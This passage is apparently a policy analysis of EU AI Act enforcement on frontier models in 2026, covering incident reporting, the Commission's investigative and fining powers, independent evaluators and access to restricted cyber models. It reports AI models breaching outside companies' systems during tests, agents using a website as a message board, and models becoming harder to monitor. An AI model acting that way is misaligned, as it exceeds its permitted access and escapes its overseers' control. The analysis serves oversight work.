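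The AI Office should have the Model Report by that day. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, on 22 June. The company must still send an interim version without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

In September, criminals find a way around the refusals and use Kestrel to break into a water company. Kestrel's provider learns of this on the 10th. How quickly it must report depends on the harm:

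| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider has until 15 September to send its first report if the criminals only stole data, or until 12 September if they seriously and irreversibly disrupted the water supply. The report covers the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response, as far as the provider knows them. A full analysis of the causes can come later. The provider must send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

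The break-in also casts doubt on the Model Report, which justified the release partly by the strength of the safeguards. The company must reassess the risks and update the report. It would have had to send the AI Office an update by December anyway, because signatories must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

The weak point in this sequence is detection, because the deadlines start when the provider learns that its model was involved, and an intruder has no reason to reveal which AI tool they used. Kestrel's provider can search its records for suspicious conversations, but the developer of a downloadable model has no such records and may learn of an attack only if investigators find traces of the model on a seized computer.

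### What the plan offers providers

The action plan changes none of these duties. The European Commission instead offers help with meeting them.

Most of that help concerns evaluation. Most leading independent evaluators are based outside the EU, so the planned evaluation capacity would give providers a European choice. It could also warn of new risks it discovers. The Commission specifies that it will not be a conformity assessment body, so it will not certify models, and a provider could receive a favourable evaluation and still be in breach of the Act. The capacity will also not help providers that release models before it is running, which will be in 2027 at the earliest.

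The Blueprint should help with mitigation by suggesting how a provider can give European defenders access to a restricted model without helping attackers. To help with incidents, the Commission wants ENISA to explore how AI providers and defenders could share more information about threats, which might let a provider learn sooner that someone has misused its model.

The plan contains nothing comparable on protecting the models themselves. None of its nine key actions deals with the theft of model weights, even though a stolen copy of a Mythos-class model would give attackers the capabilities that most worry the Commission. On weight theft, providers have only Article 55, Recital 115 and the security measures in the Code.

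## Enforcement of the AI Act and the dispute over unreleased models

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which it does mostly through its AI Office. National authorities can only ask the Commission to act. In the first year the rules applied, the AI Office relied on what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. It could press a provider to assess risks better, but it could not fine one that refused to talk. That changed on 2 August 2026, when four new powers took effect.

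### From questions to fines

The Commission would normally start with Article 91, which lets it demand the documentation a provider must keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. In each request, the Commission must state the purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The consequences of not answering are less clear. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing, which fits the wording of Article 101. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission would send a second request, and that a company would risk a fine only if it ignored that one too. The first requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer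 a simple request, and the Commission can then compel an answer with a formal decision. The Commission may intend to follow the same procedure here.

If a provider's answers do not settle whether it complies, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. Its own staff or independent experts can run the tests. The provider must give them access through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or by other technical means, which can include the source code.

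Article 93 allows the Commission to require a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can demand risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU, so press reports about a dangerous model are not enough. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a structured dialogue usually comes first. If the provider offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

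The effect of a recall depends on how the provider distributes the model. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can cut off its EU customers, much as Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. If a provider has published the weights, it can stop distributing them but cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with €50 million up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, gives false information, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure under Article 93. It must consider how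 serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider had made, including under the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Act left much of the procedure open. On 20 July 2026, two weeks after the action plan, the Commission filled the gaps with an implementing regulation, a binding act that sets out how to apply another law. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The lawyers Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova write that the regulation covers how the Commission gets access to models, appoints experts, and opens and closes investigations, and how long it has to impose and collect a fine. Providers also gain the right to see the case file, keep business secrets confidential and respond in writing to preliminary findings. These safeguards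 will slow the Commission down, but a court is more likely to uphold a fine if the company could see and answer the evidence.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, gives 29 August. That is too late for the requests themselves, because Virkkunen had told Euractiv by 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The news spread more widely on 1 September, when Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quoted a written statement by Virkkunen. Both of her statements are consistent with 24 August, which was a Monday.

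There were two kinds of request, and the often-repeated figure of more than 30 companies refers mainly to those about copyright. Euractiv reported that the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

The security questions went to an undisclosed number of developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the main topic was how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The questions also covered how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outside security advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler confirms that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. These requests went further on model theft than the action plan does.

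Virkkunen did not name the providers that received requests, but said some had received none because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but according to Cornelißen, the Commission had still not said in mid-September whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them.

### From the Hugging Face incident to December

During tests in July 2026, OpenAI models breached the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Anthropic and Google have since disclosed that their models also gained access to outside companies' systems during tests.

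OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a report on an earlier incident, in May, involving the software registry RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent researchers had made that incident public. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim of attempted exploitation. Accounts conflict on a third case, in which OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as a message board. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about it, while Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not report it.

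The Commission's statements became more critical. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control, and mentioned recall as a possibility in extreme cases. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

Five days later, Virkkunen announced in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". The same day, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the Euronews report, states that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. One subject was whether companies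 run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

In November the Commission asked both companies for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December 2026 the Commission had requested information but had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no measure under Article 93 and no fine. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined, called on the Commission to follow up its requests with every further step the Act allows. The letter also urged the EU to build the capacity to check what providers say about themselves, since a request for information yields only the provider's own account.

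Four months is a short time for such a case. According to Patašiūtė and colleagues, the Commission announced fines of €890 million for Google and €550 million for AliExpress under other digital laws in July 2026. It had opened both investigations about 28 months earlier, in March 2024. At that pace, an AI Act case opened in October 2026 would end in early 2029, and by then providers will have replaced the models in question several times.

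### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team 38. Other published figures are similar. Agence Europe reported that 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would enlarge the office by about a quarter, but they depend on the 2027 EU budget.

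Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that such a small staff should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. The AI Office can also draw on outsiders. The scientific panel has 60 members, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the office on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. The RubyGems case suggests the channel could be valuable, because the office cannot ask precise questions about an incident it has not heard of.

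Some in Parliament doubt that this is enough. Axel Voss, a German MEP from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### Whether evaluation must come before release

In its press release on the action plan, the European Commission stated that under the AI Act advanced models "must be evaluated" before companies place them on the EU market. Providers carry out this evaluation themselves and need no permission to launch. Technology companies dispute that providers have a legal duty before launch, as Euronews reported in July.

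Several parts of the Act support the Commission's position. The risks covered by Article 55 include those from a model's development, the notification required by Article 52 can be due months before launch, and recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular" before a model is first placed on the market. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the scope of providers' obligations say that a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first phase of training. In September the Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

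The companies can point to the Act's definitions. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market from the definition of "general-purpose AI model". Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity before that point. These provisions suggest that an unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose AI model, and that a company with no other model is not yet a provider. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

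Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing "in real world conditions", which remains subject to the Act. The Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A developer whose model escapes and gets into another company's systems has not chosen to run such a trial, although the phrase may seem to describe that situation.

Neither the guidelines nor the recital can override an article, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission has the better argument when a developer intends to release the model. Under the companies' interpretation, the early notification in Article 52 would concern something that is not yet a general-purpose AI model, and the word "development" in Article 55 would have little effect. EU courts usually avoid interpretations that leave a provision without effect. The exclusion in Article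 3(63) does seem to cover a purely experimental model that is never used outside the laboratory.

The dispute also affects when the Commission can act more than how much work the provider must do. The developer of Kestrel, the imaginary model, tests it from April 2027 and releases it on 1 June. The company has to do the evaluations in either case, because from the day of release it must be able to show that it has assessed the risks. But if the AI Office asked for the test results in April, the company could reply that the Act does not yet apply to Kestrel, and the AI Office would have to wait until June or go to court. The Commission's statement is therefore right as a condition for entering the market, but it is much less certain that the Commission can enforce that condition before launch.

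The life-cycle approach can also help the Commission, because the guidelines treat later versions that the same provider trains from an existing model as part of that model. Developers often work this way. If an unreleased version comes from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission can argue that the company has already placed the model on the market and that the exclusion no longer applies. Only a model from a new pre-training run would clearly count as unreleased.

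The Act can also cover a model that its developer has not offered to anyone. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected. A developer that uses an unreleased model to run a service it sells in Europe could fall outside that exemption.

### Releases to selected partners

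Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview raises the related question of whether supplying a model only to chosen partners counts as placing it on the market. Under Article 3, placing on the market means the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act sets no minimum number of customers. If a single bank in Frankfurt uses a restricted model through an API under a contract with the provider, the provider has very probably placed that model on the EU market.

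A provider could avoid this result by choosing only partners outside the EU. An American software company might then use the model to repair products that it sells in Europe without the model itself reaching the EU market. Alternatively, the provider could describe its partners as testers. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules, says that handing over pre-production units for testing does not count as placing them on the market. This argument is stronger for a short, supervised trial than for a partner that spends months using the model to secure its own systems.

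If the early access that the Blueprint is meant to encourage counts as placing on the market, the provider must meet the Article 55 duties before the first European partner receives the model. European partners would be better protected, but a cautious provider would have a reason to leave them out of the first group given access.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the July incident involved two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. The exclusion for pre-market models cannot cover a model already on the EU market, even if OpenAI was testing it internally at the time. The unreleased model is a harder case. Huxiu argues that the exclusion covers it because OpenAI was using it for research and never planned to release it. The Commission could answer that the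 unreleased model belongs to the life cycle of a released one, but only if the two share a pre-training run.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. The clearest example would be an incident involving only a new, unreleased model. The duty also covers only "serious" incidents, and Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting that word narrowly.

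The Commission has not conceded that there is a gap. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower AI development, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the powers exist. He told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, run its own evaluations and require mitigation, but that the Commission must give it political backing, resources and expertise. Other MEPs have proposed new liability rules that would let victims of harm caused by AI seek compensation without waiting for the AI Office.

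Benifei spoke of restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", a condition that limits what the Commission could do about a similar incident. Withdrawing or recalling a model has no effect if no customer has it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut the model down and is using another. Pandit suggests that regulators spell out the safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. Such a measure would address the actual danger, but Article 93 would first require an evaluation that raised serious concern. If the model had not been released, the company could refuse access for that evaluation and argue that the Act did not yet apply. The Commission would then have to fine the company or back down. If the company challenged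 the fine, the Court of Justice could decide whether the Act applied.

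## How models would be evaluated and tested

The AI Office can evaluate models itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, but its safety team had only 38 people in July 2026. The evaluation capacity proposed in Key Action 1 of the plan would give the Office evidence from outside specialists on how dangerous a model is. Key Action 3 proposes a separate testing platform, where organisations such as hospitals and energy companies would test whether AI can help defend their networks.

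The same result could count against a model at the capacity and in its favour on the platform. If a model breaks into a simulated power company within an hour, the capacity would report a serious risk, but a real power company that saw the result on the platform might want to use the model to look for its own weak points.

| | Evaluation capacity | Testing platform |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Assess a model's risks and safeguards | Test how well AI performs a defensive task |
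| Who runs it | To be chosen through a Commission call | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre (JRC) |
| Who uses it | Providers of general-purpose AI models, and the AI Office | Operators of critical infrastructure and public authorities |
| What comes out | Evaluation reports and early warnings | Participants' own results, combined findings and ENISA guidance |
| Link to the AI Act | Supports compliance with Article 55 through the Code of Practice | None |
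| Planned date | 2027 | Q4 2026 |

### The evaluation capacity

The Commission plans to launch a call to set up the capacity. The plan does not specify the capacity's legal form or budget, or whether providers will pay for evaluations. The work must include cybersecurity, and the Commission expects it to extend to biotechnology and other areas, building on existing skills in the Member States. The call does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. Applicants will need time to bid, and the winner will then have to hire scarce specialists, so a first evaluation looks more realistic in late 2027 than early that year.

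The Commission specifies in a footnote that the capacity will not be a conformity assessment body, which under EU product law is a body that tests, inspects or certifies products against legal requirements. Under the AI Act, some high-risk AI systems need such a body's approval before they can go on the market. The Act has no such procedure for general-purpose models, so the capacity has no certificate to issue, and making it a gatekeeper would require amending the Act. The footnote also protects the AI Office, because if the capacity could certify a model, the provider would cite the certificate whenever the Office questioned the model's safety.

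The capacity's work also differs from an evaluation that the Commission orders under Article 92, for which the Commission may appoint independent experts. A provider that refuses access for such an evaluation can be fined, whereas working with the capacity would be voluntary. Article 68(2) of the Act requires the experts to be independent of every AI provider, while the Code of Practice requires outside evaluators to be independent only of the provider that engages them. An institute that earned most of its income from OpenAI could therefore evaluate an Anthropic model under the Code, but would be unlikely to qualify to do so for the Commission. When the AI Office began to develop criteria for evaluators in June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) expressly excluded the Article 92 experts from the discussion.

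The AI Office also buys technical help directly. The European Commission says one of its calls for tenders on AI safety included a contract to evaluate the safety and security of AI agents.

### How a report reaches the AI Office

The Act does not require outside evaluation, since recital 114 lets providers test their models with their own staff or with independent testers. The Code of Practice is stricter. Under Appendix 3.5, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must, with two exceptions, have independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks as well as testing it themselves.

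Suppose the capacity is running in April 2027 and the developer of Kestrel, the imaginary model, engages it to test for cyber offence. The company has to provide enough access, information, time and computing power for a serious test. Where appropriate, this includes access to the version of Kestrel with the fewest safeguards, since evaluators can learn little about how well a model could attack if it refuses to try. The company may not store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission, because it could otherwise learn what the tests contain and train Kestrel to pass them.

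The capacity then gives the company a written report. Under Measure 7.4 of the Code, the company must include any available reports from its outside evaluators in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office. It must also explain why it chose this evaluator, what access it provided, and whether and how the findings affected its decision to release Kestrel. An unfavourable report would not block the release, but the company would have to justify going ahead, and the AI Office would know from the report what to ask about.

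This route has two weak points. The first is that the company must pass on outside reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive contract between the company and the evaluator could therefore keep important findings from the AI Office, at least until the Office used its power to demand information. The Commission could prevent this at the capacity by requiring every contract to let the AI Office see the full report.

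The other issue is timing. If the company sends only an interim Model Report at release, it must describe how outside evaluators influenced the decision but need not include the evaluators' reports. So Kestrel could go on sale on 1 June, and the AI Office might not see the capacity's findings until the full report arrives on 22 June.

Outside testing continues after release. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including versions with few safeguards. Signatories select these evaluators using published criteria. The chapter, whose drafting Samwald and colleagues led, also bars signatories from retaliating against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing user data. Signatories generally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.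 Continued testing could matter for hacking skills in particular, because outsiders may discover new ways around a model's safeguards months after its launch.

### When a provider may do without an outside evaluator

One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk, and there must be no other reason to think it more dangerous. A small, cheap version of Kestrel could qualify, but a model like Claude Mythos Preview could not have qualified by comparison with its predecessor because it was much better at writing exploits.

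An earlier model can also lose its status as a reference. If the September break-in at the water company gives the developer reason to believe that Kestrel's risks are no longer acceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference model for the cheap version or do the work it skipped, including outside evaluation.

The other exception applies if a provider looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The provider must start looking early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. It must also justify its use of the exception in the Model Report.

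This makes the evaluation capacity more important than its voluntary status suggests. A provider can currently argue that the few good evaluators were busy, but that would be harder if an EU-backed evaluator with cyber expertise were available. A small capacity would be enough. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. If each released two models a year that needed outside testing, there would be 10 to 30 cyber evaluations a year. At about four weeks each, one to three teams could handle them, although companies often release models at around the same time. Covering all four risks the Code singles out would take about four times as many teams.

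### Criteria for third-party evaluators

Under the Code, an outside evaluator must have expertise in both model evaluation and the risk in question, have good information security, and promise to protect commercial secrets if it needs to see them. It must also have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider.

These conditions leave a lot of room for interpretation. The Code sets no limit on how much of its income an institute can get from an AI company and still count as independent of it. An institute that gets 5% is probably independent, and one that gets 60% probably is not. The Code also does not specify how much hacking experience a team needs before its failure to break a model's safeguards is reassuring.

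In the plan, the Commission promises to propose criteria for evaluators. The AI Office had already invited experts to discuss them almost four weeks before the plan appeared, and experts from 19 organisations attended an online workshop on 15 July. The office's 21 October report, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, covers a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Participants were generally positive but raised questions and concerns, and suggested criteria for judging financial and management independence. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change. By early December, the Commission had presented a proposal to experts but does not appear to have adopted final criteria.

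The criteria could change what providers do without any amendment to the Act or the Code. Signatories have already accepted, in the Code's recitals, that its safety chapter should be interpreted in line with AI Office guidance on the Act, and they have to explain their choice of evaluator. A company that picked a low-scoring evaluator when a higher-scoring one was available could expect the AI Office to give the results less weight and ask more questions. Most companies would rather avoid that, so evaluators would have a reason to meet the criteria even if not required to. A company that has not signed the Code is not bound by Appendix 3.5, but the AI Office could still use the same criteria when deciding how far to trust its evidence.

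Strict criteria can also make it easier for a provider to claim that it could not find a qualified evaluator, because fewer would qualify. The AI Office therefore needs enough good evaluators before it sets such criteria, which is another reason to create the capacity soon.

The Code does not require evaluators to be European. It defines independence by their ties to the provider, which does not exclude an American company or a British government institute. Since most of the leading evaluators are outside the EU, criteria that favoured European ones too strongly would cut providers off from much of the best testing, at least until the EU had built up its own.

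### Evaluators inside AI companies

In July 2026, models gained access to other companies' systems during testing by their developers. A four-week test before launch would not have revealed much about these incidents, so the AI Office is considering embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators have access similar to that of employees to a company's models, systems, staff and documents, over a longer period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November invites experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. Questions include whether evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally, when the company may delay publication, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade evaluators.

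The November call cites the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the AI company, and no payment that depends on their findings. They also want companies to admit several evaluation organisations and let them disclose where they disagree. These conditions are stricter than the Code's in some respects. For example, the Code prohibits financial dependence but does not rule out an evaluator that also sells other services to the provider.

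Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). These teams would presumably answer to public authorities, whereas embedded evaluators would be independent. Neither the Act nor the Code requires companies to give outsiders such long-term access, so for now it depends on the companies' consent.

Martino Lena argues that access alone is not enough, because providers make many judgements that shape the result, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. A public taxonomy would make these choices visible without telling providers how to make them. The Code already requires signatories to justify their acceptance of risks to the AI Office, describe their tests and record key decisions. But it does not require a common format for these choices, so companies are hard to compare.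 The public also sees at most a summary.

### Comparison with the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, is the obvious template for the evaluation capacity. It tests advanced models, often before release, and the Commission cites its research at the start of the plan as evidence that AI is quickly getting better at hacking. Euronews reported in July that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies have preferred to have their models evaluated there because the institute has no regulatory power. They can show it a dangerous capability without giving evidence to an authority that might fine them.

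The British approach depends on voluntary cooperation, which a company can end if it dislikes the institute's findings. The EU can compel a provider to give access, but a provider that fears a fine has less reason to offer more than the law requires.

The evaluation capacity could not fine anyone, but the Commission would support it and expects its work to help the AI Office enforce the Act, so companies may treat it as part of the regulator. The Commission could reassure them by limiting what the capacity passes on to the AI Office, but that would make it less useful to the Office. Having the British institute test models instead does not completely avoid the problem, because a signatory that relies on those tests to comply with Appendix 3.5 must include any available report in its Model Report, subject to confidentiality.

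Britain's other advantage is staff. In the statement they published with the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter noted that the institute had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying well above normal government rates and hiring quickly. They warned that such experts would keep choosing the institute over the AI Office unless the Commission changed how it recruited. They also recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit, which had well under half that many a year later. An independent body might be able to pay more and hire faster than the Commission, which would be a good reason to set the capacity up outside the Commission.

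The EU and the UK also cooperate through an international network of public bodies that evaluate AI, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute presented guidance agreed within the network on choosing benchmarks, comparing results and drawing out a model's full abilities. The choice of method can change the result. For example, a model may fail a hacking task with a small computing budget and complete it with a bigger one. Common methods would make it easier for the AI Office to rely on a British evaluation, and could spare companies from repeating the same tests for several governments. Under the Code, if the AI Office endorses the network for this purpose, signatories must consider relevant information from it when they identify a model's risks.

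### The testing platform

Operators of critical infrastructure can't safely try out a new AI tool on a live system, because a tool that finds and repairs flaws might also shut down a substation or disconnect medical equipment. The testing platform is meant to show how AI performs at tasks such as scanning for vulnerabilities, fixing them and responding to incidents before anyone relies on it. Part of the testing would take place on cyber ranges, which are simulated copies of real systems and networks.

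ENISA, which has a mandate to support cybersecurity across the EU, would control access together with the JRC and combine the results. The Commission wants them to reuse what exists, so they could upgrade a platform the JRC already runs and would build new cyber ranges only for sectors that have none. Companies can pledge their own ranges and may receive combined findings in return. ENISA would also apply what it learns to its public advice on using AI securely, which could benefit organisations that never use the platform.

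The results do not count towards compliance with the AI Act. Suppose a hospital group finds that a model repairs 90% of the flaws in a simulated ward without disrupting any equipment. That would help the group decide whether to buy the tool, but it would learn little about whether criminals could misuse the model or how well the provider protects it. The provider could not use the result in place of an evaluation under Appendix 3.5.

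On 9 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that ENISA and the JRC were still building the platform and that it was due by the end of the year. It does not appear to have opened by early December.

ENISA and the JRC were already testing models. ENISA was testing a couple of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, and it had access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The JRC was studying the abilities, limits and risks of Chinese, American and European models. According to Stanciuc, a Commission official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the JRC's tests, so those tests cannot replace the evaluation capacity.

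Participants on the platform will have to bring their own access keys for the models, use their own tools, pay their own costs and take responsibility for their testing methods. This keeps the platform cheap for the EU but favours large organisations, since a small water company may not have the money or staff to run a useful test. Because participants must bring their own keys, the platform will not give anyone access to a restricted model. A bank that already has access to Mythos could test it there, but a bank that Anthropic has turned down would have to use another model, such as one it can download.

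## Access to models that companies restrict

Providers decide who may use their strongest cyber models, on the testing platform or anywhere else. In the plan, the European Commission accepts that safety may justify these limits, but it objects that providers often do not disclose how they choose organisations or how organisations can apply. Key Action 2, the Blueprint, is meant to show providers how to give Europeans access. The Record considered the Blueprint the plan's most significant measure.

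### How Anthropic and OpenAI chose their users

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, the programme through which it released Claude Mythos Preview in April. The goal, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, was to secure critical software before similar capabilities became widely available. The programme later grew to roughly 200 organisations. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names the US government as a member, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* names NATO. Members may use the model only for defence, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, as Techzine reported in June.

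OpenAI approached the EU sooner. On 7 May, its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a model for security work. Within days the company offered this model to European businesses, governments and cybersecurity authorities, and to EU bodies including the AI Office, according to Quartz (2026). The Commission welcomed the offer but could not yet say who would receive the model. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as candidates. The providers' access procedures were opaque, and the EU had no procedure of its own.

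The Next Web reported that thirty MEPs from six political groups had called for ENISA to get access to Mythos, and that Parliament's internal market committee had invited Anthropic to a hearing, which the company declined, citing short notice (*EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). According to the privacy association IAPP, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would ensure that it received access "if needed" once the AI Office's enforcement powers started in August.

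Those powers would have been a poor substitute for an agreement. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model, but not obtain it as a tool for defending European networks or pass it on to a hospital that wants to scan its own systems. ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act, later obtained access to the model by negotiation. The Next Web presented this as an early example of regulators examining models under Article 55, but that article only sets out providers' duties.

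### When ENISA got Mythos

Reports conflict on when ENISA's access began, largely because some treated an offer as if it were working access.

The offer followed a meeting between Anthropic and the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. But an ENISA official said soon afterwards that the agency did not have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model. Heise, citing the Financial Times, noted that the two sides also had to agree on how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos.

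The US export controls of 12 June interrupted these talks. The summary of Constantin's article a week later lists ENISA as "cut off", which suggests that it had been using the model. In July, Euronews reported that ENISA had gained restricted access through Glasswing. Yet on 10 September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the agency had now gained access to Mythos 5. Regnier confirmed that day that ENISA "has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is now testing it", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

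The September date is the reliable one for Mythos 5, since it comes from a named official and refers to actual testing. The earlier reports probably describe the place in the programme that ENISA was offered in late May. ENISA may have briefly tried the preview before the US order, but no official confirmed this.

ENISA therefore waited about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos and more than three after the offer, but it received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. One likely reason for the faster access is that the agency already had an arrangement with OpenAI. It had previously received GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

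However, an arrangement for access to one model does not guarantee access to the next. Techzine reported that ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, the latest version at the time. According to an insider, the British AI Security Institute did not get it either, although it had tested the original Mythos early. This weakens the idea that Anthropic was singling out the EU. It also means that a European body can finish months of negotiations and still be a version behind when it starts testing.

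### What the Blueprint should contain

The Blueprint was due in the fourth quarter of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published it by 5 December, though it still had until the end of the month. The action plan remains the best guide to its contents:

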